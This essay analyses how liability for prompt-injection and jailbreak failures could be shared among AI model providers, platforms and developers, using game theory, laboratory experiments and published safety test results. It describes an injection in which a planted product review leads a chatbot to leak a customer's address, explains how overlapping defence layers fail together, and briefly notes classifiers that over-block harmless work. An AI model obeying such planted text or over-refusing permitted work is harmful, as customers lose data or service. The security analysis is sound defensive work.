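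Under a due-care rule, companies have reason to meet the standard however the court divides the damages, provided it sets the standard correctly. Suppose two companies can each meet the standard by spending 20, and an accident would cause 100 in damages. If both were careless, the court would charge the first company 90 and the second 10. The first company spends 20 to avoid owing 90. The second would then owe the full 100 if it were careless, because it would be the only careless party, so it spends 20 too.

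Guttel and Leshem would keep strict liability but change how it is shared. When either component can prevent the accident, the careful company should pay less than its proportional share, and sometimes nothing. When both must work, the careless company should pay less than its proportional share, which removes the incentive to shift blame. They acknowledge that this conflicts with fairness, because a company would pay more or less for the same carelessness depending on how its component interacts with another company's.

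A provider, a platform and a developer also form a chain, in which an early failure can damage everything that follows. In *Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment*, Gudmundsson, Hougaard and Sethuraman (2024) asked how a supply chain should share the losses from such failures. In their model, each company invests in reliability without the others seeing how much, and if one fails, all the later ones fail too.

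Gudmundsson and colleagues prove that charging the whole loss to the first company that fails can make companies spend far too much on preventing failure. In the example in their proof, nearly all the loss comes at the end of the chain, and each company spends almost that full amount to avoid being held liable. Ten companies could together spend nearly ten times the loss they were trying to prevent.

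Under an efficient rule, the first company to fail pays only for the harm its failure adds. Suppose a provider's failure costs the developer $20,000 and leads to another $100,000 in later losses. If the developer was 90% likely to succeed at its own part, there was a 10% chance that the later losses would have happened anyway. The provider should then pay $110,000 and the developer $10,000. The 90% is calculated by assuming that the developer invested efficiently, because nobody can observe how much it actually invested.

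These payments add up exactly to the loss and still lead everyone to choose the best level of effort. Holmstrom's theorem rules this out when only a team's joint result can be observed, but it doesn't apply to the chain because everyone can see which company failed first. After a prompt injection, the first failure may be hard to identify. In the chain model, later companies also can't repair an earlier failure, whereas a developer's limit on the order-lookup tool can stop a theft after the model has obeyed the attacker.

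### Attackers who look for the cheapest opening

Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in *Secure or Insure?*, examined the three rules alongside two others in which the attacker goes after whoever has the least protection. They also gave each party a second option, "self-insurance", which reduces the size of a loss but not its probability. Examples would be keeping backups or removing home addresses from the chatbot's order records.

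In their additive game, protection depends on the average effort of the whole group. A party protects itself only if its expected loss exceeds the cost of protection multiplied by the number of parties. If protection costs $20,000 and the expected loss is $50,000, two parties might protect themselves but three would not, even though a group of any size would be better off if all its members did. Under the weakest-link rule, suspicion alone that one party will neglect its part can lead all the others to buy self-insurance instead of protection. With ten parties, each 5% likely to neglect its part, there is a 40% chance that at least one will.

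Under the best-shot rule, Grossklags and colleagues find no stable outcome with protection when identical parties decide at the same time. Each wants to protect itself if no one else does and to free ride if anyone does, so they keep switching. If one party did the work and the rest did nothing, none would gain by changing, but it is hard to decide which party that should be. Grossklags and colleagues conclude that this game benefits most from a central planner.

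In their "weakest-target" games, the attacker hits only the least protected party, as a spammer looking for any vulnerable machine might do. Each party tries to stay slightly better protected than the rest, and for almost all settings they spend more on protection than would be best for the group. When an attacker can always break into the weakest target, a planner acting for the group would leave one party exposed and have the others do just enough to be less attractive targets. The exposed party could be a honeypot, a decoy built to attract attacks. This model fits competing chatbots better than the layers of one chatbot, since a leak through one layer usually harms the others too.

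Varian considers an attacker who also decides how hard to work. The outcome depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's, and the side with the lower ratio of cost to benefit wins. Suppose each unit of effort costs the attacker $10,000, and success would bring in $120,000. A developer with only its own $100,000 at stake would have to defend itself as hard as it could, and the attacker would keep attacking. A developer liable for the full $140,000 has the lower ratio, so the attacker gives up, and the developer needs only enough effort to deter further attacks. This supports making one company bear the full loss, provided that its controls can stop the attack without help from the others.

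In *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2010), Böhme and Moore model a defender who faces the same attacker over many rounds. In each round the defender decides which attacks to block, and the attacker uses the cheapest one left open. The attacker knows what each attack would cost but the defender is unsure, so waiting to see where the attacker strikes can be cheaper than blocking everything in advance. Böhme and Moore conclude that underinvestment is sometimes rational even when effective defences exist and the defender can install them independently. The best balance between blocking attacks in advance and waiting depends on how much the defender knows about future attacks and how much extra it costs to upgrade afterwards.

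Böhme and Moore's defender pays for its own mistakes, so it has reason to wait only when waiting is likely to save money overall. The owners of separate controls may not have the same incentive. Suppose the cheapest way to steal the retailer's order records is through a planted review, and the next cheapest is through a faulty plugin that another company maintains. Once the developer blocks the first route, the attacker turns to the second. The plugin's owner could have fixed the fault in advance, but if the first theft through the plugin would cost the owner nothing, the owner will prefer to wait even when the expected damage to the retailer far exceeds the cost of the repair.

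## What tests of layered AI defences show

The combination rule for defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection depends on where the controls are placed. To reach the furniture retailer's order records, a planted instruction might have to get past the platform provider's input filter, then the model's trained resistance, and then the developer's check on each action before the chatbot takes it. Because these controls are successive, the attack fails if any of them works. If the controls miss attacks independently, halving any one miss rate halves the number of successful attacks, whichever company does the work. This matches the previous section's formula for the additive rule, in which each unit of effort removes the same fraction of the remaining risk.

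Successive controls follow the best-shot rule instead if every attack that beats the strongest control also beats the rest.

Other controls each guard a separate route to harm. The chatbot might read product reviews, the retailer's help pages and a supplier's stock data, with a different company screening each. Suppose the screens miss 5%, 10% and 20% of planted instructions respectively. An attacker who knows these rates will use the stock data and succeed 20% of the time, so the weakest-link rule applies. Cutting the miss rate for reviews to 1% would not change that. An attacker who doesn't know the rates, and tries each route once, has a 32% chance of getting through at least once.

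A real chatbot has both broad and narrow controls. The model reads all the text, so its resistance to attack protects every route. The limit on the order-lookup tool protects only other customers' records.

### Three controls in a row

If the layers act in succession with the same miss rates, and their misses are independent, the platform's filter lets through 5% of attacks, or 5,000 of every 100,000. The model obeys 10% of those, or 500, and the developer's check misses 20% of those 500, or 100. So 0.1% of attacks succeed.

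Independence is a strong assumption, because an attack that gets past the filter may be unusually well disguised and therefore more likely to get past the model and the check too. If 50% of the attacks that get past the filter also get past the model, and 60% of those then get past the check, 1,500 of 100,000 attacks succeed, or 1.5%. That is 15 times as many as if the controls failed independently, even though each control could have the same miss rate as before when tested alone.

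The table also shows what happens if the platform provider improves its filter so that it misses only 1%.

| Per 100,000 attacks | Pass the filter | Also beat the model | Also pass the check | Attacks the check stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 5,000 | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Overlapping misses | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Independent, better filter | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
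| Overlapping, better filter | 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 200 |

If the filter and the check miss attacks independently, the better filter cuts the check's contribution from 0.4 to 0.08 percentage points, even though the check works as well as before. This gives the developer a reason to stop maintaining the check.

Suppose there are 100,000 attacks a year and each successful one costs the people affected $100. The check saves $40,000 a year with the old filter and, if misses are independent, $8,000 with the new one. If the check costs $15,000 a year to maintain, dropping it once the new filter is in place makes sense for everyone. But if the misses overlap, the check still saves $20,000 and is worth keeping. A developer that wrongly assumed independence would drop it. Even with the true figure, a developer that bore only half the losses would also drop it, because it would save only $10,000 itself.

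A low miss rate also protects less when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, 200 attempts give the attacker an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. At 1.5% per attempt, the chance is 95%.

### Injection tests with and without added safeguards

Developers of the leading models publish their test results in safety reports called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports how often prompt injection succeeded with and without added safeguards. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its system card in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

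In the coding and computer-use tests, the added safeguard is a set of probes that check what a tool returns and flag text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. In the browser tests, it is "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, first without these safeguards and then with them. All the models used extended reasoning.

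| Setting | Scenarios × attempts | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 40 × 200 | 9.26 / 2.05 | 9.70 / 2.42 | 2.68 / 0.39 | 0.30 / 0.09 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 40 × 200 | 56.87 / 12.80 | 86.87 / 34.09 | 90.93 / 18.21 | 19.47 / 15.76 |
| Computer use | 14 × 200 | 0.07 / 0.07 | 2.50 / 1.93 | 0.18 / 0.18 | 2.25 / 1.46 |
| Browser use | 110 × 10 | 2.64 / 0 | 6.04 / 0.09 | 2.09 / 0 | 0.28 / 0 |

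The security company Gray Swan supplied the automated attackers for coding and computer use. These attackers train on the scenarios used in the test, which makes it harsher than most real attacks. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of the product, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The browser attacks came from professional testers, who developed them against an older model.

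Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut the success rate per attempt on Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters. But with 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without probes. The extra layer would therefore do little to stop a persistent attacker unless someone also limited or detected repeated attempts.

In the browser tests, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without safeguards, and none succeeded with auto mode. The unprotected version exists only for testing, because the probes always run in the product that Anthropic tested.

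OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports injection results for the whole system, not for each layer. On a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,810 attacks that had worked in public competitions, an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario had an 8.5% chance of success against Astra, down from 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was 1.0% on a nearly identical set. The comparison with Fable is rough because OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic left out its injection-specific protections. Anthropic also warns that models do worse on this benchmark if contestants targeted them in the competitions.

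### Layers that fail together

If Anthropic's probes and models failed independently, the probes would let through about the same share of the attacks that beat each model. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, that share was 20% for Opus 5, 23% for Fable 5.1, 39% for Fable 5 and 81% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 resisted the most attacks on its own, and the attacks that did beat it were the most likely to beat the probes too. One would expect this if some attacks are hard for any control to recognise.

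Other reasons are possible, such as probes that work better on some models than on others. Measuring the overlap directly would also require the probes' miss rate on attacks that the model resists by itself.

Results from the two coding attackers are another sign of overlap, because they show that better attacks sometimes weaken both layers at once. The stronger attacker did better against every model. A larger share of its successful attacks also got past the probes for Fable 5 (39%, compared with 25% for the weaker attacker) and Opus 5 (20%, compared with 15%). For Fable 5.1, the share was almost the same for both attackers.

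Shared training data could have the same effect. If a company trained both its model and its filter against one automated attacker, both might miss the kinds of attack it never produces. OpenAI trains Astra to resist an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and also uses GPT-Red in its tests. In its fixed set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI takes half the prompts from an attacker that wasn't used in training, which helps to reveal attacks that the model hasn't learned to resist.

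Controls that examine different things may be less likely to miss the same attacks. Anthropic's probes check incoming text, while the classifier in auto mode checks outgoing actions. Disguising an instruction as harmless may not hide the action that results. The near-zero browser results fit this explanation, but the browser attackers had only ten attempts per scenario and had not prepared their attacks against the newer models.

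One control can also undermine another. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that looks for attempts to misuse it for hacking and sends suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful injection, so every successful attack was against Opus 4.8. The requests that Fable 5.1 answered may have carried weaker attacks, so it might not have stopped all the attacks sent to Opus 4.8. Still, Anthropic says this rerouting explains most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and the company's more resistant models in the earlier coding test, and that it is working on how its classifiers interact. On the Gray Swan benchmark, rerouting made no measurable difference.

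If one company were accountable for the misuse classifier and another for resistance to prompt injection, each could pass a test of its own control while the combination let attacks through. So even when every control has an owner, someone also needs to be accountable for testing the finished product.

### How much the added layer still contributes

The added safeguards have contributed less as models have improved. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, reports how often prompt injection attacks in a browser succeeded against three models. Added safeguards cut the success rate from 80.41% to 7.43% for the older Opus 4.6, a drop of 73 percentage points, and from 55.41% to 4.05% for Sonnet 4.6. For Mythos Preview, only one attack in 148 succeeded without the safeguards and none succeeded with them, a drop of less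 than one percentage point.

Computer-use tests show a similar change. VentureBeat reported that an attacker with 200 attempts against Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. By September, Gray Swan's attacker succeeded in two of 14 scenarios against Fable 5.1, whether the probes were on or off. The tests may have changed in between, but a manager seeing these results could reasonably ask whether the probes were still worth running.

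In the coding tests on Fable 5.1, the probes lowered the earlier attacker's success rate by seven percentage points and the stronger attacker's by 44. A layer that contributes little against today's attacks may therefore be valuable against future ones. A company that won't have to pay for future losses has little reason to spend money on that protection.

These tests can't show whether companies would actually drop such a layer. Anthropic trains the model, builds the probes and sells the finished product, so a failure in any of these layers hurts it. It kept its probes running even where they made no measurable difference. OpenAI's account of its work on Astra describes strengthening its classifiers for GPT-5.6 and then investing further in the model itself. Neither case shows what a separate platform provider or developer would do after someone else became accountable.

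Success rates alone can show how much protection would be lost if a company neglected a layer, but not how likely the company is to neglect it. To learn that, researchers would have to change who is accountable and then observe each company's spending. They would also need to know each control's expense and other drawbacks, including the harmless requests it blocks. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers still block some harmless work because the company chose a wide safety margin.

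### Jailbreaks and differences between developers

How well a model resists jailbreaks depends heavily on how much work its developer has done to protect it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the safeguards of leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. AISI also found that the strength of safeguards varied between models and that every system it had tested had weaknesses.

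Xander Davies of AISI gave similar figures in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, which covered universal jailbreaks, the kind that get past a model's safeguards reliably enough to help with a long harmful task. Over six months, the time needed to find one rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models, which Davies credits to engineering investment. Differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will be safer. If a provider stopped investing in safeguards, progress in general capability probably wouldn't make up for it.

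AI companies' defences still differed widely in 2026. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that less than $300 was enough to break either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that $24 was enough in Grok's weakest area. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack the testers tried, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either model that would cost less than about $14,000. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard of defences that other developers already use, so the weaker companies could improve without inventing anything new.

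Someone seeking dangerous instructions can try any public model, so FAR.AI argues that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. If so, extra work by the developer with the strongest safeguards gives the public little protection, though it still helps that developer's own customers. An attacker who wants a retailer's records can't choose among models, because the retailer has already chosen one.

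Trajectory Labs, one of Anthropic's outside testing teams, tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours, with more than 6,500 requests, and did not get a working cyber exploit from it alone. In four sessions, the team did get one by also using a less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results on their own.

Astra's refusal training has also improved. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's system card exclude the product's classifiers and other safeguards, so they measure only the model provider's layer. As with the first control in the three-control example, when this layer improves, fewer attacks reach the others.

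### Controls in the application

Some of the largest differences depend on choices that the application developer may make. Cisco (2026) ran the same multi-turn jailbreak tests on Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on lowered the attack success rate by almost 45 percentage points. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction for prompt injection, where the stronger coding attacker succeeded in 19% of attempts against Sonnet 5 with reasoning and 40% without it.

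A developer might turn reasoning off to save money or give faster answers, without knowing that this weakens the product's defences. Cisco wants model providers to publish the safety effects of such settings. The developer can be accountable for choosing the setting, but needs the provider's test results to choose well.

The developer can also write safety rules into the chatbot's standing instructions. OpenAI tested a policy that tells a model when to ask the user for approval, for example before a purchase. Its tests used realistic workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted harmful outcomes such as unauthorised payments and leaked data. They did not test prompt injection. The policy lowered the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Astra's rate of data leaks was slightly higher with the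 policy (4.5%) than without it (4.3%).

A confirmation policy written as an instruction works only if the model follows it. An injection that overrides the developer's other instructions could override this one too, so the policy's failures are likely to overlap with the model's. If the application's code enforces confirmation instead, the payment cannot go through until the user approves it, whatever the model has read.

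Code also enforces the limit on the order-lookup tool, so the limit holds even when the model follows a planted request for another customer's order. Anthropic measures how often the model follows an injected instruction, so its tests could count such an attack as a success even though the retailer's customers would lose nothing. If the limit has no faults, attacks could succeed against the model 57% of the time and still almost never steal another customer's records.

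The same limit does not stop the attack described at the start, in which a planted review tells the chatbot to send the signed-in customer's own address to an outside site, because the tool is supposed to return that address. Stopping the theft in code requires another control, such as a list of the sites the chatbot may contact. Each limit blocks only its own route, so extra work on the order-lookup tool can't make up for a missing list. The model provider can train the model so that the attack succeeds less often, but only someone who controls the application's connections can close the route.

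## Whether a second responsible party dilutes effort

Economists and psychologists have studied directly, mostly with students, whether people neglect a job once someone else is also responsible for it. Other researchers have looked for such neglect among nurses and guards. The effect depends largely on whether the second party duplicates the first party's job, as when two companies filter the same product review, or has a separate job, as when one company trains the model and another limits the model's access to order records.

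### Shared results in the laboratory

Harrison and Hirshleifer had pairs of people contribute to a shared good. When one person chose after the other, people free rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, as Hirshleifer's theory predicts. When both chose at once by sealed bid, they made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal.

*Excludability* (Croson, Fatas and colleagues, 2015) compared the same rules in larger teams. The researchers put 272 economics students into fixed teams of four for 20 rounds. In each round, every student divided some money between a private account and a team project. The project's output was the lowest contribution, the highest, or the average (a version of the additive rule), and every member received twice that output. In some teams, the lowest contributor in each round got nothing from the project for that round. The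 table gives averages over all rounds, as a percentage of the maximum.

| How contributions combined | Contribution | Output | Contribution, lowest excluded | Output, lowest excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 31 | 31 | 88 | 88 |
| Weakest-link | 22 | 13 | 44 | 26 |
| Best-shot | 35 | 79 | 99 | 100 |

Without exclusion, the weakest-link teams contributed least, even though every member's contribution was essential. They earned 52% of the maximum possible, compared with the 50% they would have earned by contributing nothing. So the favourable result for pairs did not hold in teams of four whose members chose simultaneously.

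In the best-shot teams, one member contributing everything would have been enough, which is an average contribution of 25%. The teams contributed more than that, but the highest contribution averaged only 79%. In a typical round, a team contributed 1.4 members' worth of money, and about 0.6 members' worth was wasted because someone else had contributed more. Naming one contributor could have prevented both the waste and the shortfall. This supports making one company accountable for a control when a second company would only build a copy of it.

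Excluding the lowest contributor almost eliminated free riding under the additive rule. Under the best-shot rule, it led nearly everyone to contribute everything. That was too much, because by the payoff formula four full contributors earn less in total than the teams earned without exclusion. Under the weakest-link rule, exclusion helped much less until the excluded member's share went to the others, which raised output to 61%.

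A retailer could similarly drop whichever supplier takes the least care, if it could observe their care. The students saw a list of contributions after each round, and the experimenters enforced the exclusion. Companies would need an audit to observe care and a contract to enforce exclusion.

It also matters whether the parties act in turn. Under the additive rule, Varian expected that a first mover, such as a model provider, might leave the job to the second. In a two-person experiment on public goods, Gächter (2009) found that total contributions were lower when people moved in turn, but first movers gained less than predicted. Second movers were willing to punish a first mover who free rode, but unwilling to reward one who contributed. A developer with customers to protect might be less willing than these participants to punish its model provider at its own expense.

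### Large groups and pairs

The best-known experiments on the weakest-link rule are those of van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design. Each student chose an effort level from 1 to 7, without talking to the others, and then learned the lowest choice in the group. The payoff in dollars was

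0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each member earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Someone who chose 7 while another member chose 1 earned only $0.10.

In groups of 14 to 16, effort fell, and by the tenth round 72% of the students had chosen the lowest level. When the experimenters made effort free, 96% chose the highest level by the fifth round, so the students understood the game. After the experimenters restored the cost, 84% dropped to the lowest level within five rounds.

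Students did far better when they kept the same partner, and 90% of students in these fixed pairs reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, effort showed no clear trend. A provider and developer that expect to work together for years are more like the fixed pairs, while a developer that switches models whenever a cheaper one appears is more like the students who changed partners.

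Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects results from several studies of this game. The table shows the groups' fifth-round results.

| Group size | Number of groups | Everyone at the highest level | Someone at the lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

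The students cut their effort because they doubted one another, not because they could gain by letting others do the work. In this game, slacking lowers the slacker's own payoff too. Suppose each of the others is 95% likely to choose 7 and will otherwise choose 1. With one partner, 7 is clearly the better choice. With 14 others, the chance that all of them choose 7 is only 49%, and the safe choice of 1 pays slightly more on average.

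AI products with two to five layers are in the range where the results change fastest. If each layer guards a separate route to the order records, adding a company could discourage the others even though it shares no duty with them. Making only one company responsible wouldn't help, because each route would still need protection. Each company would need evidence that the others are doing their part.

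Weber tested the effect of such evidence by starting with pairs and adding people until each group had 12 members. When newcomers had seen the group's earlier results, several groups kept their effort above the lowest level, and some stayed at the highest. When newcomers had not seen them, effort fell to the lowest level in every group, as it did in all five groups that began with 12 members. For a company joining an existing product, the nearest equivalent to those earlier results would be the test records of the layers already in place.

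Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, reviewed later experiments and concluded that such coordination failures are probably the exception, both in and outside the laboratory. Groups did better when high effort cost less, joint success paid more, or they played for longer. Two-way communication eliminated failure in a related two-person game. Companies can talk and sign contracts, so they are less likely to fail this way than the silent groups of 15 students whose coordination collapsed. However, contracts give companies no assurance about work that nobody can check.

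### Waiting for someone else to act

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the volunteer's dilemma, a version of the best-shot problem. Any one of N people can secure a benefit b for everyone by acting, but whoever acts bears a loss c, which is smaller than b. Each would rather act than see nobody do it, but would prefer someone else to act. Two companies could be in this position if both have noticed a faulty plugin and each is waiting for the other to switch it off.

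If the parties are identical and cannot agree on who should act, the symmetric solution is for each to act at random, with a probability that leaves the others indifferent. Someone who acts gets b − c for certain. Someone who waits gets b unless all the others wait too. These are equal when the chance that all N − 1 others wait is c/b, so

chance that any one party acts = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

chance that nobody acts = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

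The table shows the chance that at least one party acts.

| Number of parties | Cost is half the benefit | Cost is a tenth of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 99% |
| 3 | 65% | 97% |
| 5 | 58% | 94% |

Adding a second party therefore lowers the chance that anyone acts, as well as each party's own chance of acting. The drop is large for expensive controls and small for cheap ones. When the cost is half the benefit, going from one party to two lowers the chance that anyone acts more than going from two to five does, so naming one owner for an expensive control could help even when only two companies are involved.

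People seem to volunteer more than this solution predicts. In Croson and colleagues' best-shot game, the formula predicts that each student contributes 21% of the time and that somebody contributes in 60% of rounds. Contributions actually averaged 35%, and output averaged 79% of the maximum.

The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested a similar situation in 1968. Students talking over an intercom heard what sounded like another participant having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who thought four others were. The other voices were recordings, so the students couldn't tell whether another listener had already gone for help.

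This is strong evidence that sharing responsibility reduces each person's effort, but weaker evidence that it leaves victims worse off. If two real listeners had each been 62% likely to help, independently, the chance of at least one helping would have been 86%. With five listeners at 31% each, it would have been 84%, so the additional people would have almost exactly offset each person's lower chance of helping.

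Later studies found further limits to the effect. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Peter Fischer and colleagues found that the presence of other bystanders reduced helping less when the emergency was clearly dangerous. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and someone was more likely to intervene when more people were present.

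Bystanders can see both the danger and what others are doing, but companies may see neither when an injected instruction sends a customer's address to an outside site. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, describes a related problem called pluralistic ignorance, in which people conclude that nothing is wrong because nobody else looks concerned. A platform provider that hears no complaint from the developer might draw the same conclusion. But unlike a bystander, the provider may have a contract that requires it to look for attacks, and it may lose customers if it doesn't.

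### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals often give a second nurse the same duty to check a medicine before a patient receives it, in order to catch whatever the first nurse missed. In a 2012 systematic review, Zayed Alsulami and colleagues found only one randomised trial of the practice. In that trial, having two nurses give medicines instead of one reduced errors by 29%, from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses. Alsulami and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to support or reject double checking, and Alain Koyama and colleagues concluded much the same in a 2020 review.

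A 29% reduction is modest for a complete second check. The second nurse may have missed most of the errors, or the first may have taken less care because a colleague would look. The error rates fit either explanation, but they show that any slackening by the first nurse was too small to cancel the benefit of the second check.

A 2021 observational study by Johanna Westbrook and colleagues suggests why second checks may catch so little. They watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, but only 36 received an independent one. For more than nine in ten of the 3,563, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second. When a double check was required, doing it made no clear difference to errors. Doses that nurses chose to double-check when it was optional had fewer errors, although those nurses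 may have been more careful anyway.

A platform's filter could lose its independence in the same way if the developer labels each product review "safe" before sending it on and the filter takes the label into account. The filter would then repeat the developer's mistakes. If the platform provider had a written duty to test the reviews without seeing the label, its check would be independent, and auditors could verify this from the logs. The nurses all worked for one hospital, which had rules about double checking but left them little time to follow them. Separate companies could face the same time pressure, and a contract that only required "a second check" wouldn't relieve it.

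### More guards at nuclear sites

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less safe. One danger is a common-mode error, a single fault that defeats the whole system, as an infiltrator among the new guards might. Another is social shirking, in which guards do less because they rely on one another. A third is overcompensation, in which managers who feel safer take greater risks.

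Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined the numbers behind the shirking argument. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so it falls to zero with six guards. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each additional guard. If guards succeed or fail independently, the whole force's effectiveness is as follows:

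| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The second guard improves security in every column, including Sagan's. Two guards would be worse than one only if each guard's effectiveness fell from 75% to below 50%. The same calculation applies to two companies running copies of a filter. If one filter working alone would miss 1% of attacks, two neglected filters are worse only if each misses more than 10%, assuming they miss attacks independently. If both miss the same attacks, any neglect makes two filters worse than one.

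Bunn had no data showing which column is closest to the truth. He also described ways extra guards could increase effort. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were outgunned, and they expected their colleagues to run too. A force large enough to win might stay and fight. As in the weakest-link experiments, confidence in others can encourage effort.

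A larger force also makes it easier to apply a "two-man rule", under which nobody is alone where a single insider could cause a catastrophe. The second person has a distinct duty to watch the first. A platform provider that audits an AI developer's access limits would have a similar duty, and its work would be easier to identify than if the two companies shared responsibility for a filter.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms, with managers who responded to every fall in security by hiring more guards. Common-mode errors made this policy backfire. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse, but overcompensation alone did not make the policy backfire. An outside company that filters the chatbot's messages has to receive them, so customer data could leak from that company too, even if every company works as hard as before.

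### When free riding outweighs the extra check

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, worked out when free riding makes a redundant system less reliable. In the model, each of n people independently monitors a system for errors. The system contains an error with probability α₀, and each person misses it with probability α. If everyone misses it, the system crashes and each person pays a penalty B. Monitoring costs c(α), which rises as α falls.

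Each person reduces α until a further reduction would cost as much as it saves:

α₀αⁿ⁻¹B = −c′(α)

As n rises, everyone becomes less careful, because someone else will probably catch the error. The chance of a crash is α₀αⁿ. If both sides of the equation are multiplied by α and divided by B, this becomes −αc′(α)/B. Cheng shows that adding people lowers the chance of a crash only if

|αc″(α)/c′(α)| > 1

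This condition concerns how quickly the cost of further improvement changes. In the units of effort used earlier, each unit removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. A second monitor makes the system safer if each person's later units cost more than the earlier ones, and less safe if they cost less. If every unit costs the same, free riding exactly cancels the benefit of the second monitor.

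Suppose an attack will succeed unless it is stopped, and each company responsible for stopping it loses $100,000 if it succeeds. A developer working alone adds effort until the next unit would cost $10,000, which equals its expected loss at the remaining 10% risk. If the platform provider starts running the same check, each company does less than the developer did alone, and the risk depends on what their next units of effort would then cost. The risk falls to 6% if each company's next unit would cost $6,000, and stays at 10% if units always cost $10,000. It rises to 14% if the next unit would cost $14,000, perhaps because neither company runs enough tests to use its equipment efficiently.

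In Cheng's model, a new monitor faces the full penalty without reducing anyone else's. The two companies could instead split a single $100,000 loss. If each unit of effort cost the same, they would then leave a 20% risk, twice what the developer would leave on its own. If the cost of each unit rose in proportion to the effort already made, the risk would stay at about 10%. Adding a responsible party can therefore have quite different effects from dividing the existing responsibility, even when both companies do the same job.

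The model assumes that nobody can see how carefully anyone else works and that penalties come only after a crash. If an auditor could penalise a missed check before any attack occurred, each company would be much less tempted to rely on the other. A company worried about its reputation would also have more to lose than B. But Cheng's condition still matters where two companies run the same filter and a customer sees only the attacks that get past both. That condition depends on the cost of each company's next improvement, which their customers rarely know.

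## What happened when losses from card fraud, scams and cloud breaches were reassigned

Who pays for a successful attack has changed several times for banks, shops and cloud companies. These cases are closer to the question than games played by students, because real companies chose how much to spend and real criminals chose where to strike. They are also harder to interpret, because technology, crime and other rules were changing at the same time and no comparison group stayed under the old rule.

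### Disputed cash withdrawals

The oldest comparison concerns customers whose statements showed cash-machine withdrawals they had not made. The computer scientist Ross Anderson advised in a dozen court cases about such withdrawals and drew on them in *Liability and Computer Security* (1994).

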